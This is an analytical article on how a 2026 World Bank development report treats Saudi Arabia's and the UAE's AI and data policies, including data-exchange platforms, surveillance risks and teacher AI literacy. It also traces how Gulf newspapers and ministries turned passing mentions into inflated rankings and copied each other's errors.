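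### How the Saudi data platform works

Saudi Arabia set up the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) in 2019. The report uses SDAIA's platform as an example of data exchange, which lets one agency use records that another holds. Without a shared platform, each pair of agencies needs its own connection and usually its own agreement. Sixty agencies could need up to 1,770 connections, compared with 60 if they all connect to a shared platform.

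The World Bank team describes the parts of such a system in general terms. Application programming interfaces (APIs) let one computer system send requests to another. Common identifiers make it possible to match records about the same person, and a catalogue shows which data exist. Agreements set out who can see what. Suppose a family applies for housing support that depends on its wages. A simplified exchange could work like this:

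1. The housing agency finds in the catalogue that the social insurance agency holds wage records.
2. The two agencies accept a standard agreement on which details the housing agency can request and for what purpose.
3. When the family applies, the housing agency sends a request through the API with the applicant's national identity number.
4. The platform checks who is asking and whether the agreement covers the request.
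5. The social insurance agency's system finds the record and returns only what is needed, such as whether the wages are below the limit.
6. The platform logs the request, so that an auditor can later see who asked for what.

The full wage record never leaves the social insurance agency. The WDR doesn't say which of these features the Saudi platform has.

Data exchange matters for AI because many useful applications need records from several agencies. A model that identifies vulnerable children may need health and school data, and one used to find conflicts of interest may need to compare public contracts with company registers. Training a model on such data without copying them into one place is harder than answering a single request for data. One way to do this is federated learning, in which each agency trains the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model.

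On page 286, the report is ambiguous about where the Saudi data stay. It describes the platform as keeping data "within its own systems", which could mean SDAIA's. The Saudi versions are clearer. MCIT refers to the entities' "respective systems", and Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Among the Top 10 Global AI Investors* (2026), a Saudi Press Agency text, has "their own systems".

An endnote in the WDR supports the Saudi reading. According to the endnote, the arrangement works if technical capacity is spread widely across agencies, but a central design run by one capable team may be better if it isn't. This caveat would make little sense if SDAIA held all the data. The need for widespread capacity also limits how far a poorer country can copy the Saudi design, because every agency has to keep its own system running and its records in order. If the social insurance agency's server fails,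 for example, the housing agency can't process applications.

The figure of more than 60 agencies comes from a Saudi Press Agency release about one of SDAIA's own reports, and it was almost two years old when the WDR came out. It is the number of agencies whose data the platform integrates, and it doesn't measure how much they use the platform. A useful evaluation would also cover how many requests the platform handles, how often it matches the wrong records and how much time it saves applicants. Saudi Arabia's second place in the GovTech Maturity Index doesn't show how well this platform works.

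### Who decides on AI in the UAE's federal government

On page 279, the World Bank report argues that governments waste digital talent if they hire experts but give them no say over AI purchases, system design or budgets. Its main example is Brazil's gov.br platform, which has more than 156 million registered users and offers over 4,000 public services. It then cites the UAE, which has AI executives in federal bodies and a single authority for AI, data and digital government.

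The WDR doesn't say what these officials can decide, although its argument depends on that. An AI executive who can stop a purchase or change a contract has far more influence than one who only advises a minister. Al Bayan reports that the Bank considers the arrangement a model that helps governments make effective decisions about buying AI, but the WDR makes that argument about digital teams in general. It doesn't say that the UAE's officials have bought better systems.

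The authority was probably also too new to have produced results. The WDR cites a 2026 Global Government Forum article about the authority's creation, so the authority had probably existed for only a few months when the WDR came out in August. The WDR gives no starting date for the AI executives.

Spotlight 7, a short chapter at the end of the WDR, recommends a central layer that sets common standards and a second layer of ministries and agencies that apply them in their own fields. The UAE's authority and its AI executives seem to fit this pattern, although the chapter's case studies are Singapore, Egypt and Bangladesh.

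According to the team, a lead agency brings technical knowledge and continuity, but other ministries often dispute its authority over them. A new specialised body can also be "AI-washing" if it lacks the resources to change anything. How well the UAE's arrangement works therefore depends more on the authority's legal powers and budget than on its existence. Such bodies are not unusual in rich countries, since 39 percent of the 69 high-income countries in the team's data have a dedicated AI agency.

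### AI literacy for teachers

On page 243, the UAE appears alongside Singapore, which has a national AI curriculum, and Rwanda, which is trying out AI lessons in secondary schools. The report uses "AI literacy" to mean understanding that a convincing answer can be wrong, making a habit of checking answers, and using AI tools ethically. It doesn't require coding.

A competency framework sets out what people in a particular role should know and be able to do. The team's source is a 2025 UNESCO paper on the UAE's "National Educators Competency Framework", so the framework apparently covers teachers, not pupils or the whole workforce. The paper's title also mentions "AI-enabled assessment", which suggests that part of the initiative is about using AI to assess people rather than teaching them about AI.

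Al Bayan presents the measure as a way to prepare the workforce for the future and says it focuses on using AI responsibly and checking its output. That description closely resembles the WDR's general definition of AI literacy, which the WDR does not attribute to the UAE's framework.

If the framework is for teachers, it fits better with the WDR's argument, on the same page, that teachers need more training. In an international survey, 65 percent of teachers reported a high need for training in the use of AI, but only 41 percent had received any. A framework can define what teachers should know, but it doesn't train them. According to the WDR, structured training is most likely to change classroom practice when it is combined with coaching and learning from colleagues. The WDR doesn't say how many teachers in the UAE have had such training or whether their pupils have become better at spotting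 AI's mistakes.

### The UAE and Pax Silica

Chapter 6 of the World Development Report lists 14 countries, including the UAE, as signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, part of an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The list also includes Qatar, but not Saudi Arabia.

The World Bank team uses the declaration to argue that dependence on a powerful country can influence a government's choice of technology even without any pressure. The signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade. The team also allows for another motive, the chance to invest in AI infrastructure as a partner, and MGX's part in Stargate is consistent with that. But the team's data describe the signatories as a group, so they can't show why the UAE signed.

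### Privacy and the power of the state

The World Bank team warns in chapter 6 that AI "strengthens the state's hand, for better or worse". Watching a whole population used to take many people, but facial recognition can now pick out individuals in a crowd, and language models can scan millions of messages. The team cites research which found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import such technology, especially after unrest, and that the technology then suppresses further unrest. At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019.

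The report says surveillance is most dangerous where few institutions can restrain the government. Its pages on surveillance don't name Saudi Arabia or the UAE, but this applies to both countries, since neither has an elected parliament with the power to pass or block laws.

A data platform can add to the state's power even if every agency keeps its own records. Separate storage makes it harder for a thief to steal everything at once, but does little to stop an official who has permission to search all the systems. With one identity number, such an official could combine a person's health, wage and court records into a profile without a central database. The report points out that people often have no choice about giving the state their data, for instance when they pay tax or register a birth.

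Governments can also find new uses for a system after they have built it. The World Bank team cites Israel, which developed phone tracking to fight terrorism and then used it to find people who might have been exposed to COVID-19. That led to legal challenges. The team warns that many developing countries lack the independent courts and privacy regulators needed to prevent such reuse.

The Saudi government presents its platform as a way to protect data. MCIT says this kind of exchange strengthens "governance, trust, and data protection", and the text in Alriyadh Daily describes the sharing as "organized and secure". This is plausible up to a point, because a platform that limits and logs each request is safer than officials sending one another spreadsheets, but the state would be enforcing these limits on itself.

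Data-protection laws do not fully solve this problem in either country. SDAIA has supervised Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law since it took effect in September 2023, so the body that runs the platform also oversees how others use personal data. The UAE's 2021 federal data-protection law exempts government data and government bodies that process personal data.

The WDR also describes systems that give people outside government more control. India has developed consent managers, services that let people grant or withdraw permission for particular uses of their data. In Ukraine, the campaign group Transparency International uses machine learning to find suspicious government contracts, which has helped save billions of dollars in public funds. This works because the government's purchasing system is open to outsiders.

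The report also raises the concern that AI systems can flag people without human review, and that those people may be unable to contest the result. An important safeguard for residents of Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be the right to see which officials have looked up their records, and to appeal a decision to someone outside the agency that made it.

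## How Gulf media and ministries reported the findings

The World Bank launched the WDR on 4 August 2026, and the first Gulf stories on it focused on developing countries. Emirati newspapers began covering the UAE's standing on 6 August, and Saudi state bodies and newspapers began covering Saudi Arabia's on 12 August. Most of these later stories seem to be based on a few texts, so they repeat the same claims, omissions and mistakes.

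### Launch coverage

Fitzgerald's 4 August article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, opens with the warning that developing countries have only a narrow window to gain from AI. It contains no country rankings and includes the caution that most developing countries can't realistically build frontier models soon.

According to Fitzgerald, the WDR's director, Nayyar, described the two Gulf states in an interview as case studies of the move from adopting AI to advancing it. This is a paraphrase, so Nayyar may have put it more cautiously. This description goes further than the WDR, which mentions both countries only in passing and uses Singapore, Egypt and Bangladesh for its case studies of AI institutions. It also skips adaptation, the step that the WDR expects to benefit developing countries most.

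Still, the remark came from the person who led the work, so it is better support for calling the two countries models than most of what later stories cited. Al Bayan, Gulf News and the Saudi ministry MCIT didn't use it.

On 5 August, coverage still focused on the report's general message. *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026), in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, credits the French news agency AFP and quotes Gill, the Bank's chief economist, as saying that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it". *AI can deliver a century of development in a decade* (2026), on the business site TradeArabia, includes the condition that governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Fitzgerald's article also has the line about a century of development in a decade, so both articles probably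 took it from the Bank's launch material.

News coverage from outside the region was similar. *World Bank Warns Developing Countries* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency PTI that Deccan Chronicle ran on launch day, had a headline about the risk of falling behind. India features far more in the WDR than either Gulf state, so PTI had plenty of material to write about India's successes instead.

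### Two Emirati newspapers with the same mistakes

Al Bayan, which belongs to the government-owned group Dubai Media, published its story on the afternoon of 6 August. In the headline, it called the UAE one of the most prominent global powers in AI, but in the first sentence it described the UAE more mildly as one of the prominent "rising" countries.

The story draws on small details from all over the WDR, including an endnote that lists the governments that answered a survey. Someone probably searched the document for the country's name and collected the results. That is a sensible way to find a country in more than 340 pages, but it separates each mention from the argument around it, and Al Bayan then made several of them sound more important:

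- The UAE was one of 17 high-income economies that completed the core of the Bank's survey. Al Bayan presents this as confirmation of the country's active role in shaping future policy.
- The WDR includes TII, the maker of Falcon, in a list of eleven organisations with downloadable models. In Al Bayan, TII is one of the world's most important institutions in the field.
- The World Bank team writes that economies behind the frontier are "actively building competitive AI hubs". Al Bayan's subheading has the UAE succeeding in building a globally competitive hub for talent.
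- Al Bayan attributes the UAE's position partly to large investments. The WDR's endnote on the 15 leading countries for private AI investment doesn't include the UAE.

Ata's article in Gulf News was online by the next morning. According to the headline, the Bank ranks the UAE "among global leaders", and according to the title written for search engines, the Bank names it a "global AI leader". The WDR contains no overall ranking or list of leaders.

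Almost everything in Ata's article is also in Al Bayan's, including two mistakes, the top-ten place for ChatGPT use and the first place for top AI talent. Two writers who each worked directly from the WDR would be unlikely to make the same two mistakes. Ata also mentions a national "skills framework" where the WDR has "competency framework", which could easily come from translating an Arabic text back into English. Ata may therefore have condensed Al Bayan's story, or both newspapers may have used the same press release.

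The similarities between the two stories don't show who wrote the original. The Emirati state news agency, WAM, would be an obvious source, but neither newspaper credits it or any other agency.

### A more careful account with a wrong number

On 8 August, Middle East AI News published the most accurate story about the UAE. Its headline says only that the report "refers to" the country's progress. The article correctly places the UAE among the top 20 countries for ChatGPT use, calls the Bank cautious about naming leaders and notes that the Bank did not frame the report as a ranking exercise. Unlike Al Bayan and Ata, it also directs readers to the report.

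Middle East AI News puts the big American cloud companies' projected capital spending for 2026 at $572 billion. The correct figure is $775 billion. The $572 billion is the UAE's GDP, which Figure 2.1 of the WDR shows for comparison. Middle East AI News also says the sum exceeds the GDP of several countries, including the UAE, which compares the UAE's GDP with itself. Al Bayan gives the correct figure, though it is less reliable on most other points.

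Middle East AI News made a smaller error in the talent figures, giving Britain's long-run average as 2 instead of 20. The outlet discloses that it wrote and edited the piece with the help of AI, but it is unclear whether that explains the errors.

Middle East AI News also placed the UAE tenth for net flow of top AI authors and inventors, two days after Al Bayan had placed it first. Tenth is correct for 2011–24, though only among the 21 countries in the data. For 2025, the year Al Bayan was writing about, the UAE tied for fourth. Middle East AI News took the older ranking as a sign that the country is weaker in frontier research than in its wider workforce, and didn't mention the improvement in 2025.

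### Two Saudi versions

Saudi coverage began on 12 August with MCIT's statement. The Saudi Press Agency (SPA) distributed an Arabic text that matches it almost point for point. The business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah published this text at 21:01. Al Madina's *تقرير البنك الدولي 2026 يبرز تقدم المملكة في الاستثمار واستقطاب الكفاءات* (2026) followed at 21:13 under the ministry's headline, and Al Yaum published its version within the hour. The English-language Alriyadh Daily reprinted the ministry's statement word for word.

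MCIT's text is easy to trace because it leaves the UAE out of the WDR's list of leading economies for AI workers on LinkedIn. Al Eqtisadiah, Ajel News, Fast Company Middle East and the Pakistani state news agency APP all have the same incomplete list. The Emirati newspapers included Saudi Arabia in theirs.

SPA also distributed a shorter version that opens with the data authority SDAIA and its platform for government data, and doesn't mention the ministry. The ministry's version begins with investment and names SDAIA only later. Alriyadh Daily ran the shorter version too, as did UNA, the Bahraini site GDN Online and Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank*.

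In August 2026, SPA reported the World Bank's sentence on the platform as the Bank's recognition of SDAIA. The World Bank team had based that sentence on a 2024 SPA release about one of SDAIA's own reports and had added no new evidence.

The table compares what the main accounts took from the WDR.

| | Fitzgerald, 4 Aug. | Al Bayan, 6 Aug. | Ata, 7 Aug. | Middle East AI News, 8 Aug. | MCIT, 12 Aug. | SDAIA version, 12–13 Aug. |
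|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT use | – | UAE in top 10 | UAE in top 10 | UAE in top 20 | – | – |
| Top AI authors and inventors | – | UAE first (2.58) | UAE first (2.58) | UAE tenth, 2011–24 | Saudi Arabia 3.08, no rank | Saudi Arabia 3.08, no rank |
| AI workers on LinkedIn | – | All five economies | All five economies | All five economies | Four, without the UAE | Saudi Arabia only |
| Private AI investment | – | – | – | – | Saudi Arabia in top 10 | Saudi Arabia in top 10 |
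| Frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

The UAE can't have been first if its net flow was 2.58 and Saudi Arabia's was 3.08. Readers could have caught this mistake by comparing the two countries' coverage, without opening the WDR.

The Saudi texts gave the 3.08 figure without a unit, which made it easy to misread. The SDAIA version mentions LinkedIn in one sentence and 3.08 in the next, and Asharq Al-Awsat combined them, reporting a net inflow of 3.08 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members. The LinkedIn figure in the AI Index's ranking is 1.77, and the 3.08 is a monthly count of people in a much smaller group.

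### How a mention became a ranking

MCIT's wording on investment is close to the WDR's, but the claim changed as other outlets rewrote it. Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among top 10 global AI investors* (2026) appears to be a new translation of the Arabic text, with "ranked" in place of "placing". Its headline also describes the country as an investor, although the statistic counts money that Saudi AI companies received.

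Syria's state news agency shows the same confusion in *Arabia Saudita se consolida entre los diez mayores inversores privados en IA* (Almalla, 2026), which counts the kingdom among the ten largest private investors in AI. Akhbaar24's headline, *المملكة ضمن أكبر 10 دول في الاستثمار بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, omits "private", so its claim also covers state spending.

| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
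| WDR, page 250 | "among the top 10 countries in terms of global private AI investment" | – |
| MCIT | "placing the Kingdom among the world's top 10 countries" | Almost nothing |
| Ajel News, text | "ranked among the top 10 countries worldwide" | A passing mention became a ranking |
| Ajel News, Alriyadh Daily and Asharq Al-Awsat, headlines | "top 10 global AI investors" | Recipients became investors |
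| Akhbaar24, headline | Among the ten largest countries in AI investment | "Private" is missing |
| Al Yaum, headline | An advanced global model in the AI race | Investment is no longer the subject |

Al Yaum's headline calls Saudi Arabia as a whole an advanced model, which seems to combine two phrases from the SPA text. SPA writes that the WDR gives an "advanced picture" of the kingdom's standing, and it uses "model" to describe how government agencies share data.

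Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world's top 10 for private AI investment* (2026) gets the kingdom's position right, but it credits the World Bank with a ranking made by Stanford HAI, which placed Saudi Arabia tenth. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Ranks 2nd Globally in World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index 2025* correctly credits the Bank with a ranking of its own. According to the article, that index covers 197 economies and gives the kingdom a score of 99.64 percent.

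### What the national stories left out

On its web page for the report, the World Bank puts much of its hope in "small AI", low-cost tools that reach people by text message, voice call or basic phone, even where electricity and internet access are limited. Neither the Emirati newspapers nor the two Saudi versions mention this idea, though it is probably the one that matters most to the report's intended readers. They also don't explain that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as high-income countries, are not the report's main subject.

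These texts also omit the sums invested, so a reader can't tell that tenth place in private AI investment meant 0.7 percent of the American total. None gives a page number where readers could find more. They leave out the WDR's warnings about surveillance, although these are clearly relevant to a platform that links the records of more than 60 government bodies.

MCIT's coverage is better than that of the Emirati newspapers in some respects. It explains the WDR's framework at length, including the concentration of models, chips and data centres in a few countries and companies, and says that countries can benefit from AI without having the largest models. It also discloses that MCIT's minister sat on the report's advisory panel, which the SDAIA version doesn't mention.

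Fast Company Middle East leads with Saudi Arabia's investment rank but includes the warning that concentration could widen economic and technological divides. Its article is one of the few Saudi-focused stories to mention the UAE, noting that the Bank had earlier described both countries as leaders in AI readiness.

MCIT's statement includes Saudi statistics that aren't from the WDR, such as a technology workforce of about 426,000 and a digital economy worth 16 percent of GDP. Careful readers can tell these from the Bank's findings by phrases like "this momentum is accompanied by". Fast Company Middle East and APP's *Saudi Arabia among world's top 10 in AI investment* give the same numbers without a source. Because both stories are about a World Bank report, readers could easily take the numbers for the Bank's.

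APP's story also shows how far the emphasis had moved. The Bank wrote the report for developing countries, including Pakistan, but this story for Pakistani readers covers Saudi data centres, internet speeds and talent, and offers no advice for Pakistan.

Neither the Emirati newspapers nor the two Saudi versions quote an independent researcher or anyone from the Bank. None of the stories described here challenges the claims or reports a World Bank response to them. A reporter could have caught the biggest mistakes by searching the WDR for "2.58" or "ChatGPT", so the claims probably went unchallenged because hardly anyone checked them.

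### The AI Index and later reports

Gulf newspapers had treated Stanford's AI Index in a similar way in April 2026. Arab News led with Saudi Arabia ranking first in the world in AI security, privacy and cryptography. That ranking is based on the share of each country's AI inventors who work in those fields, which is 15 percent in Saudi Arabia and 13 percent in India. Multiplying these shares by the AI Index's counts of top authors and inventors gives about 500 specialists in Saudi Arabia and 6,600 in India.

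Arab News also reported that Saudi Arabia led in "women's empowerment" in AI. This claim is based on women making up 32.3 percent of the country's AI authors and inventors, ahead of 30.1 percent in Australia, which measures only their representation in one profession. Arab News ranked Saudi Arabia first for growth in the share of AI talent, while Gulf News correctly ranked the UAE first.

The April coverage had a better basis than the August coverage, because the AI Index contains dozens of country rankings. Arab News also explained net flow as the difference between arrivals and departures, an explanation missing from the Saudi texts in August. Both rounds of coverage led with the home country's best result, as journalism everywhere often does. This misleads readers more when the source is a report like the WDR, which mentions rich countries only in passing.

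The pattern continued in the autumn. On 9 October, Al Yaum published an SPA story about the Bank's new economic report on the Middle East and North Africa. The headline was that the Bank "praises" Saudi Arabia's experience in developing AI models and, according to the summary, the Bank called the kingdom a global reference. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD's 2026 ranking* (2026), also from SPA, covers a ranking of 70 countries by the Swiss business school IMD. Its summary highlights the country's second place for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks and fourth place for both carrying out a national AI strategy and companies' use of AI, but not its overall rank.

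Three reports also relied on the same investment figure, $2.03 billion, but credited it to different sources. Middle East AI News had already reported it from the AI Index when the Saudi ministry presented it in August as a World Bank finding. In November, *بـ 7.5 مليارات ريال.. السعودية عاشرة العالم في استثمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (الفهيد, 2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, reported it as new data from Visual Capitalist, a company that makes charts. Readers could have taken these reports for three separate endorsements.

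The Al Watan article is more informative than the August stories because it lists the ten leading countries with their sums, including $285.9 billion for the United States. It gives $6.9 billion as the total for the rest of the world, but that figure covers only the next five countries in Stanford HAI's ranking, from Singapore to Sweden. All countries outside the top ten together received about $15.7 billion.
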